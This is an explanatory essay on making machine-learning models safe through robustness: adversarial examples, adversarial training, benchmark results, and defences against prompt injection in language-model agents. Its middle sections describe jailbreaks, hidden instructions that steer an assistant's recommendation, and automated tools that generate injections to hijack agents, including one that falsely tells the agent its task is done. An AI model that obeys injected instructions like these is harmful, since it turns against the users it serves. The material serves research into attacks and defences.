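# Improving the model as a route to safe AI deployment: robustness, generalisation and the question of guarantees

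## What robustness, generalisation and guarantees mean

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data. Its developers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts them until the model does well on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the model follows, so it is hard to predict how it will behave on an input that was not among the examples. A hospital or bank that uses a model will give it many such inputs, and some may come from people who want it to fail.

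One way to make such a model safe to deploy is to improve the model itself. *Model enhancement* is any change, during training or at run time, that makes the model produce fewer errors. The alternatives are to prove something about the model or to restrict what it can affect.

*Generalisation* is performance on inputs that were not in the training data. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures. The network will probably manage colour pictures too, but it cannot label a fish as a fish if its training data included no fish. *Robustness* is how well performance holds up when the inputs change, whether by chance or because someone changes them.

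### Three quantities

Suppose a model has to label pictures. Write $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct label and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ scores each answer, and in the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Ordinary accuracy then concerns the average loss over the kind of inputs that the developers collected:

$$R_{\text{average}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,]$$

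$P$ is the probability distribution that the training examples are drawn from. It describes which inputs turn up and how often, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. With the 0-or-1 loss, the average loss is the error rate, and one minus the error rate is the *clean accuracy*. Developers estimate it on test examples held out of training.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs met in use and those in training, with no one causing it on purpose. The formula keeps its shape and only the distribution changes, from $P$ to some other distribution $Q$:

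$$R_{\text{shift}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,]$$

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a set of ten test collections for this problem, treats $P$ and $Q$ as mixtures of "domains" such as hospitals, countries or groups of people. A shift changes the proportions of the mixture. For example, a hospital that supplied no training data has proportion zero in training and a positive proportion after the shift. A model for spotting tumours in tissue slides got 93.2% right on new slides from the hospitals it had trained on, and 70.3% on slides from a different hospital. A model for spotting toxic online comments had 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the demographic group where it did worst.

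These figures are from 2020 and 2021. Koh and colleagues chose their collections because the drops were large, and left out other real shifts they tried that caused hardly any drop. In the tumour comparison, the slides from the new hospital may also simply have been harder to read. The figures therefore show that an unplanned shift can greatly reduce a model's performance, but not how often this happens.

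An attacker changes the problem more deeply, because an attacker picks the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the resulting quantity in a form that much later work adopted:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\big[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the picture and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, $S$ often contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, the *perturbation budget*. The $\max$ selects the most damaging allowed change for each picture separately. The formula still averages over ordinary pictures, but each picture now counts as correct only if the model gets it right under every change in $S$. The share of pictures that count as correct is the *robust accuracy*.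 Since leaving the picture alone is one of the allowed changes, robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy, and it can be much lower.

### How an accurate model fails under a tiny change

A model simple enough to work through by hand shows why. Suppose a colour image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 1, making 3,072 numbers in all. A *linear classifier* multiplies each number by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. It answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that a picture of a cat has a score of 0.5.

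Now allow each of the 3,072 values to move by 8/255, or about 0.03. Image files commonly store a colour value in 256 steps, so this is a move of eight steps, which a person looking at the picture would hardly notice. An attacker who knows the weights lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. Every one of these moves pushes the score down by 0.01 × 8/255, and together they come to

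$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

(This ignores values already at 0 or 1, which can move in only one direction.) The score falls from 0.5 to −0.46 and the answer becomes "dog".

If a coin toss decides the direction of each move, the pushes up and down nearly cancel. The typical remainder grows only with the square root of the number of values. Here it is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, so the score stays close to 0.5. Flipping the answer would take a result about 29 standard deviations from the mean, which practically never happens, so a developer could test this classifier on noisy pictures for years without finding a fault.

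The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With $n$ input values and weights of average size $m$, the worst change within the budget shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, while random changes shift it by zero on average. An attacker can therefore combine many small changes into a large shift when the input has many dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The worst change of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate to 99%. That budget is far larger than 8/255 and leaves visible marks, but people can still read the digits easily.

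They went on to argue that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. This explanation is a hypothesis for deep networks, but for linear models it follows from arithmetic. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that a small change is enough to change a linear model's answer when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. The change must also leave the correct answer the same. If someone redraws a 3 until it is a 7, a classifier that answers "7" has made no mistake.

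### What a guarantee would be

No change within the budget can move any of the cat-and-dog classifier's scores by more than about 0.96. A picture with a score of 1.2 will therefore keep its label whatever the attacker does within that budget, and no experiment is needed to show this. A *guarantee* is a proved statement that a property holds for every input in a stated set, under stated assumptions. A *certificate* is a guarantee for one model and one input, such as "no change within this radius alters the answer". It does not make the answer correct, so if the picture with the score of 1.2 is in fact a dog, the classifier will still mislabel it after any change within the budget.

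No such short calculation exists for a deep network, so researchers usually test the model by attacking it. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable, but a failed one proves little because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, nobody can be certain that a given attack has found the most damaging change. Attacks therefore give only a lower bound on how badly the model can fail, while a guarantee requires an upper bound.

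Engineers in older fields are used to stronger guarantees. CSET contrasts machine learning with aircraft, where control theory lets designers show that the chance of failure is extremely low. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held that year at the University of Pennsylvania, also discusses guarantees that hold only with a certain probability. These are easier to obtain for complex systems, but they depend on assumptions about which inputs will turn up, and they can miss the rare events that attackers look for.

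### Who attacks, and with what

Robust accuracy is undefined until $S$ is specified. For attacks in general, the equivalent specification is the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, what it may change, what resources it has and what it wants. Suppose a shop wants its newsletter to get past a spam filter. It knows that the filter counts words but not how the filter weights them, it can alter at most ten words, and it can send a hundred trial messages to its own account. The same filter may do much worse against a shop that can alter fifty words, so a robustness figure applies only to the threat model under which it was measured.

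In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals. For example, a student who downloads an openly published image classifier has white-box access and can compute which pixels of a cat photograph matter most to the label. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker sees only outputs, as when the same student uploads photographs to a plant-identification app and reads the names that come back. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, describes white-box access as a strong assumption, used mainly to test a system against the worst case. It also counts knowledge of the defences as part of white-box access. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces.

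The label "black-box" can suggest that an attacker knows less than he does. Biggio and Roli (2017) observe in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that anyone who attacks an animal classifier already knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and takes pixels as input.

Two kinds of attack that use a language model's text input have their own names. A *jailbreak* is a user's prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a pupil might word a request so that a school's tutoring assistant writes a homework essay, even though it was trained to refuse such requests. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions, hidden in material the model reads, that makes it act against its user's intent. For example, an assistant asked to compare restaurants from their web pages might recommend one because its owner added a line in invisible type telling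 AI readers to do so. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection because the instructions do not come from the user, but people often drop the adjective in everyday use.

A jailbreak defeats the developer's wishes, and a prompt injection defeats the user's. Neither has a natural $\varepsilon$. A user can type anything, so the set $S$ is close to the set of all texts, and researchers mostly report an *attack success rate* instead of robust accuracy. That rate should specify whether it counts attempts or targets. If an attack works in 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try 500 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, so nearly all targets would eventually be compromised.

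### Where the problem came from

Biggio and Roli date the earliest work on evasion attacks to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could trick a linear spam filter while leaving the message readable. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. The attacker could add items to a file but not remove any. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector could almost always get past it with 5 to 10 additions, and one who had to train a substitute detector on only 100 sample files did nearly as well.

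In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in the deep networks that had just transformed image recognition. They coined the term *adversarial example*, which now covers any input that someone has altered or written to make a model fail. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Good test results did not protect a network from these attacks. One network with a test error of 1.6% failed on every training picture at an average distortion of 0.058, whereas defeating a crude linear classifier with a test error of 20% required 0.14. Pictures made to fool one model also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair, so an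 attacker without access to a model could sometimes develop an attack on a different one.

### Three positions

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from this history, and *Science of Safe AI* lists a version of each among its defences.

One route to safe deployment is to improve the model itself, on the view that errors arise there and should be removed there. Developers can train the model on attacks (adversarial training), alter its internal representations, let it fetch documents and answer from them, or give it longer to reason. The approach succeeds if errors and successful attacks become less frequent.

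A test covers only the inputs that someone tried, and an attacker will try others. Where a failure would be grave, some people therefore want a guarantee, meaning a proof that covers every input in a stated set, before they rely on the system. The workshop's participants found this approach attractive but noted that strong bounds are difficult to achieve for large language models in practice.

One approach to safe deployment treats the model as an unreliable part of a larger system. Because the model will sometimes fail, safety comes from limiting what it can read and do and from having people or other software check its work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) puts model-level and system-level mitigations under separate headings.

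A developer can do all of these at once. People disagree about which to rely on when the stakes are high, and that disagreement comes down to several narrower ones. They disagree about whether generalising better to unfamiliar inputs makes a model harder to attack, and whether more computing power, in training or at run time, will close the gap between clean and robust accuracy. They also disagree about how much of the reported progress remains once attackers adapt to the defence. Mathematicians have proved that some defences cannot work in general, but people dispute how far those theorems apply in practice. Finally, they disagree about what should be required before anyone deploys a system: a measured failure rate, a proof, or a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

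## The case for better models: training against attacks

Suppose a company lets an AI assistant pay its suppliers' invoices. It restricts payments to a list of approved accounts and has a clerk approve anything above €1,000. Both safeguards still leave decisions to the model. The assistant judges whether an invoice is genuine and how much the company owes, and it writes the summary that the clerk reads. People who favour model enhancement argue that most safeguards depend on the model's judgment in this way, so a lower failure rate helps everywhere. If the clerk catches nine in ten wrong payments and the assistant gets 20 payments in 1,000 wrong, two of them go through. If better training cuts the 20 to 5, only one goes through in every 2,000 payments. (This assumes that the clerk stays as alert when errors become rare, and that the remaining errors are no harder to spot.)

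The best-studied way to lower the failure rate under attack is *adversarial training*, in which the developer generates attacks against the model during training and trains the model on them.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss. Adversarial training tries to lower the worst-case loss $R_{\text{worst}}$ instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\big[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\big]$$

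Developers alternate between the inner $\max$, which is the attack, and the outer $\min$, which is the training. Both need a loss that varies smoothly, because a 0-or-1 loss doesn't show which small change would help. The usual choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, which is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as it falls.

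For the inner search, Mądry and colleagues used *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which changes the picture in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss would rise if each input value rose, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the direction, up or down. Every value therefore moves by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that makes the model do worse. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. (The name says "descent" because going up on the loss is the same as going down on its negative.)

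The final picture, $x^{\text{adv}}$, then takes the place of the original in an otherwise ordinary training update with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}, y)$$

One training step on a very small model shows what training against attacks does. Suppose a classifier gets two measurements of a picture, ear shape and a faint texture in the fur. It multiplies them by weights of 0.5 and 5, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. For one cat the measurements are 1.0 and 0.2, so the total is 0.5 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.5, and the classifier correctly answers "cat". The attacker may change each measurement by up to 0.3, in steps of 0.1.

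Raising either measurement would raise the score and lower the loss, so the search lowers both. Three steps reduce the score from 1.5 to 0.95, 0.40 and finally −0.15, leaving the measurements at 0.7 and −0.1. A fourth step would exceed the budget, so the projection would undo it. The classifier now outputs "dog", and its loss has risen from 0.20 to 0.77.

For this model, the update changes each weight by the learning rate times the measurement times the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer, here 0.54. With a learning rate of 1, the ear weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.7 = 0.88. The texture weight falls from 5 to about 4.95 because the attack made the texture measurement negative. If the attacker makes the same change again, the score is 0.12 and the model answers "cat". An ordinary training step on the unaltered picture would have raised the texture weight to 5.04. Adversarial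 training thus teaches the model to depend less on evidence that an attacker can easily reverse.

In a deep network the gradient changes direction as the picture changes, so the search needs more steps. For small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, with colour values running from 0 to 255. To see whether such a search could miss much worse attacks, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at different altered pictures but with very similar losses. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD would also resist any other attack that relies on gradients alone.

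One-step attacks are a weaker search than PGD, and networks trained on them with large perturbation budgets learned to resist those attacks but had no robustness to PGD. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every picture the same label.

Adversarial training takes much more compute than ordinary training because each step in the search for an attack requires its own forward and backward pass through the network. With ten search steps and one update, it needs eleven passes where ordinary training needs one. It is typically more than ten times slower, according to Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

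### TRADES and the price of robustness

Zhang and colleagues also gave developers a way to choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. They began from the fact that a picture can fail under attack for two reasons. Either the model already gets it wrong, or the model gets it right but a change within the budget would alter the answer. The error rate under attack is the sum of these two shares. Their method, TRADES, gives each its own term:

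$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\,L(f(x), y) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\,\Big]$$

The model's output for the picture is $f(x)$, and $x'$ is any version of the picture within the budget. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered pictures. The second term penalises the model when its output for the altered picture differs from its output for the original, whether or not either is correct. This term needs no labels, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled pictures. The number $1/\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

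Zhang and colleagues tried ten settings of that number, $1/\lambda$, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. With $1/\lambda$ at 0.1, a mid-sized network had 91.3% clean accuracy and 26.5% robust accuracy. At 1 the figures were 87.0% and 44.7%, and at 5 they were 81.7% and 50.6%. Going from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4, while going from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.

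### Progress on CIFAR-10

Researchers have compared methods on the CIFAR-10 image dataset for years, mostly against attacks that can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests submitted networks with a standard set of four attacks and lowers a network's score if someone finds a stronger one. An ordinary network on the leaderboard classifies 94.8% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.0% under attack.

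The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.0% there. The TRADES network has 53.1%, although Zhang and colleagues had measured 56.6% with a weaker attack. The best score rose to about 66% by 2020 and 71.1% in 2023. A network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 has 73.7%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%. It is much larger than the 2017 network and was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images.

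That network was still at the top in 2026. An entry called MeanSparse first scored 75.3%, but a further attack reduced its score to 73.1%. The standstill may be partly due to a lack of submissions, since the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The best network still fails on about a quarter of these small photographs when an attacker makes changes that people can hardly see. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.7%.

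The RobustBench leaderboard shows how robust adversarially trained models are but not how much clean accuracy they lose, because it lists almost no ordinary models for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how far the clean accuracy of each of the leaderboard's 186 robust models falls below that of the best ordinary model, and below that of an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

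| Images and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap to a similar ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is a closer estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary models also have better designs and sometimes more training data. It is still approximate, because for about half of the models Bunzel found no published figure for the exact design and used the figure for a related design. When he kept only exact matches, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrank to 14.0 points, while the gap on CIFAR-10 grew slightly, to 7.9.

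Robust models now lose less accuracy on unaltered pictures than they used to. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% clean accuracy, about 6 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. Whether robustness is worth losing 6 points depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the ordinary model fails on every attacked picture and all errors are equally bad. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues then makes fewer errors overall if attackers alter more than about 7% of the pictures. Attacks on a photo-sorting app will probably never be that frequent, but attacks on a filter for banned images might be, since the people who post such images have a reason to alter them.

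### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

Training a model to resist attacks can also improve its accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy) when training data is scarce, perhaps because the model learns to ignore irrelevant changes. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy on small samples of handwritten digits. With more data the benefit disappeared, and adversarial training eventually lowered clean accuracy.

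They explained this with an artificial task in which a classifier must guess a label $y$ that is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first input is strong evidence, equal to $y$ in 95% of cases and to $-y$ in the rest. Each of the other inputs is weak evidence and, if there are 10,000 of them, can be a random number with mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1.

A single weak input is almost useless, but their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is correct more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained to maximise clean accuracy will therefore rely on this average and mostly ignore the strong input.

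If an attacker moves every input by 0.06, the strong input hardly changes, because it is +1 or −1. But the mean of the weak inputs shifts from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so they look exactly as if they came from the other class. The classifier that relied on them is now right less than 1% of the time, while one that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

A better classifier cannot avoid this conflict. The strong input is wrong in 5% of cases, and the weak inputs then usually indicate the correct answer. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong in 1% of all cases, so even if all its errors fall within that 5%, it follows the weak inputs in at least four out of five such disagreements. The attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95% of cases by reversing the weak inputs while the strong one is correct. The classifier will then be right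 at most one time in five, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error rate of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$ on this task. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore reach at most 76%.

The theorem shows that a trade-off can exist even with unlimited data, but not that photographs have this structure, and people seem to recognise cats both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that current models may depend on fragile evidence even where better evidence exists, so training them to ignore it could still lower accuracy. The shrinking gap on CIFAR-10 suggests that at least part of the early loss of accuracy came from the methods rather than the pictures.

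### From pictures to language models

The developer cannot run the same search on a language model, because words cannot be changed by tiny amounts as colour values can. The problem is harder with an *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as an email account or a payment system, because the search cannot follow a gradient through a tool. Developers therefore often train a second language model to write the attacks.

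That attacker learns by trial and error, or *reinforcement learning*. It writes a group of candidate attacks for one task, and each earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Training makes candidates that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two out of eight candidates work. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. The developer saves every attack that works and later trains the target model on them.

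How the target model should learn to respond depends on the attack. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the developer can train the model to refuse. In a prompt injection the user has asked for something legitimate, so an agent that stops work whenever an email contains a suspicious line blocks the attack but fails its user. The agent needs to ignore the injected instruction and still use the rest of the email.

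Developers teach this in two main ways. One is imitation, in which they record what the agent does with clean data and train it to take the same actions when the data contains an injection. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts the task itself and earns

$$r = (\text{user's task done}) \times (1 - \text{injected task done}),$$

where each bracketed quantity is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The agent earns 1 only if it finishes the user's task and does not carry out the attacker's.

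### More attacks, weaker defence

In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He, Wang and colleagues tested whether a tool that finds more working attacks produces better training data. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

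He and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a different set that covers everyday work such as banking and travel booking. Each copy faced three attacks that it had not trained on. Two of them kept rewriting the injection for about 250 attempts per task, and a task counted as hijacked if any attempt worked. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks, and the other copy in 27.5%.

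He and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. When an attack tool earns a reward for every success, training does not push it to look for a second technique once it has a good one. It might find, for example, that agents obey injections that falsely say the user's task is already finished, and then use that technique on task after task. Both tools include terms that reward variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the tool satisfied such terms by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of these rewordings may learn to resist one technique and remain vulnerable to the rest.

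To measure repetition, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of techniques. A second model graded how well the list explained attacks from an outside source, on a scale of 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.2, and the score for PISmith's list stopped improving early in its run.

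Their proposed fix, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward for new techniques:

$$r_{\text{new}} = (\text{attack works}) \times (1 - \text{how well known techniques explain it})$$

A working attack that known techniques explain completely earns nothing extra, while one with an explanation score of 0.2 earns 0.8. PIPETTE regularly updates its list of known techniques, so a new technique soon stops earning extra reward. With this reward, the grade on outside attacks rose to about 0.6.

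He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with training by imitation. The table gives the share of the 40 tasks hijacked under the most successful attack.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
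| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's collection was the largest for both models (8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B) and gave the best defence in every row. A large collection therefore does no harm in itself, and the results fit the view that variety matters more than the number of attacks.

The evidence that PISmith's larger collection was worse than RL-Hammer's is weaker. With 40 tasks, 47.5% and 27.5% correspond to 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. If the two results were independent samples, that gap would be about 1.9 standard errors, which chance could plausibly produce. In the other three rows the two tools differ by only one or two tasks, once in PISmith's favour. The tasks were also unusually hard, because the researchers chose ones on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B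 (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The percentages therefore do not estimate how often the agent would fail in everyday use.

Imitation has better results than reinforcement learning in the table, but it made the agents worse at their ordinary tasks. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks with no attack present, down from 40.2%. This is similar to the loss of accuracy on clean inputs in adversarially trained image classifiers.

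PIPETTE's own training method is meant to avoid that loss. It teaches the agent to check, before each action, whether the data it has just read contains instructions and whether the planned action serves the user's request. It also scores each word the agent writes, giving a higher score if the model would have been more likely to write that word when told to ignore the injection than when told to obey it. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of clean tasks, slightly more than the 61.9% it completed before any training against attacks.

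A comparison with outside safeguards supports the argument for improving the model. He and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B against injections that imitate the formatting of a real conversation. With PromptGuard, a separate detector that discards suspicious data, 0.2% of the attacks succeeded, but the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks. With CaMeL, which separates the agent's plan from the untrusted data it reads, 1.0% succeeded and the agent finished 34% of the tasks. With PIPETTE training, 1.4% succeeded and the agent finished 58%. The trained agent could pick out the useful part of a contaminated document, whereas a detector that discards the document loses that part too.

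Persistent attackers, which rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts, did better. They hijacked PIPETTE-trained agents in up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks, depending on the model. The highest rate was for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that the same attack had hijacked in 92.5% of tasks before training. These attackers used a small model to write their injections and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE, so a better-equipped attacker might succeed more often, as happened with many earlier trained defences. PIPETTE also collects its attacks only once, from the untrained agent, so it cannot find weaknesses that the training creates.

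## The case for better models: changing internal representations

An agent trained on a set of attacks learns to resist the techniques in that set, but attackers can use others. Some researchers therefore try to change what happens inside the model. A deep network processes an input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called *activations*. The list at a given layer is the model's *representation* of the input, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Later layers compute the answer only from this list.

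People can word a request for a forged prescription in countless ways, but any wording that works must first put the model into an internal state that leads to a forgery. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that this state does not depend on which attack produced it, so a defence that acts on the state needs no list of attacks. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) add in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that internal states are more compressed and abstract than inputs. A failure that is hard to find by searching inputs may therefore be easier to find by searching internal states.

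### Robust and non-robust features

For images, much of this work builds on a theory from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a *feature* as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal is, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so under attack:

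$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\big[\min_{\delta\in S} y\,f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose an attacker can lower $y f(x)$ by 0.5. A feature with an average of 0.8 still averages 0.3 under attack and remains useful, but one with an average of 0.3 drops to −0.2, so it now points to the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call the second kind of feature *non-robust*. The many weak inputs in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task are non-robust features.

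"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether real photographs contain non-robust features. Each CIFAR-10 training picture was altered slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled as that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, where guessing would get 10%. The small changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes. In a harder version, all pictures from the same class were given the same wrong label, so what people see in the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right.

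They also tried the reverse, building pictures that contain mainly the features on which an adversarially trained network relies. If $g(x)$ is that network's representation of a picture $x$, they began with an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels to minimise

$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

The resulting picture, $x_r$, has nearly the same representation as $x$ and has the same label. Ordinary training on such pictures produced a somewhat robust network, which suggested that developers might get robust models by cleaning their data.

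Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found that the robustness almost vanishes at the usual budget, which lets attackers change each pixel value by up to 8/255. At that budget, the network trained on the cleaned pictures was right 2.0% of the time, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. At a smaller budget of 3/255, it was right 42.2% of the time, against 83.2% for the adversarially trained network and 3.7% for an ordinary one.

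Most successful attacks on this network at 8/255 again used non-robust features, even though the data was supposed to contain few of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposes a likely reason. A robust feature such as a dog's face contains small predictive parts, such as the nose, that an attacker can easily alter. A network trained in the ordinary way on pictures of whole faces may still come to rely on the nose. If so, clean data is not enough, and developers have to change how the network processes a picture.

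Some attacks use no features of the data. To identify them, Crawford and colleagues tested attacked pictures on four more copies of the network, each trained from a different random start. If an attack has little effect on the copies, it has exploited a quirk of the original network. At an attack strength of 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on the ordinary network were of this kind, but at 8/255 almost none were. Adversarial training protected against both these attacks and those that manipulate features. To manipulate features in an adversarially trained network, an attacker had to change pixel values by an average of 0.051 of their range, compared with 0.013 in an ordinary one.

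### Robust image encoders

A *vision-language model* answers questions about pictures. Many such models represent pictures using CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP is trained so that the vectors for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. In LLaVA, an open vision-language model, a language model receives the vectors from CLIP's image encoder and writes the answer. An attacker can therefore change what LLaVA writes about a picture by altering the picture slightly, in a way that changes those vectors.

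Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained only the image encoder, with a method called FARE. If $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one, FARE solves

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

The inner search looks for the altered picture $z$ whose vector is farthest from the original encoder's vector for the clean picture, and training then reduces this distance, without needing labels. The search can also leave the picture unchanged, so a small loss means that clean pictures keep nearly their old vectors. This lets the language model use the new encoder without retraining.

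Schlarmann and colleagues proved a bound on how much such a change can affect CLIP's comparison of a picture with text. If the picture's original vector has length 10 and the new one differs from it by 0.5, the picture's cosine similarity with any text vector changes by at most 2 × 0.5/10, or 0.1. The bound takes the difference between the vectors as given and does not limit how far an attack can move them.

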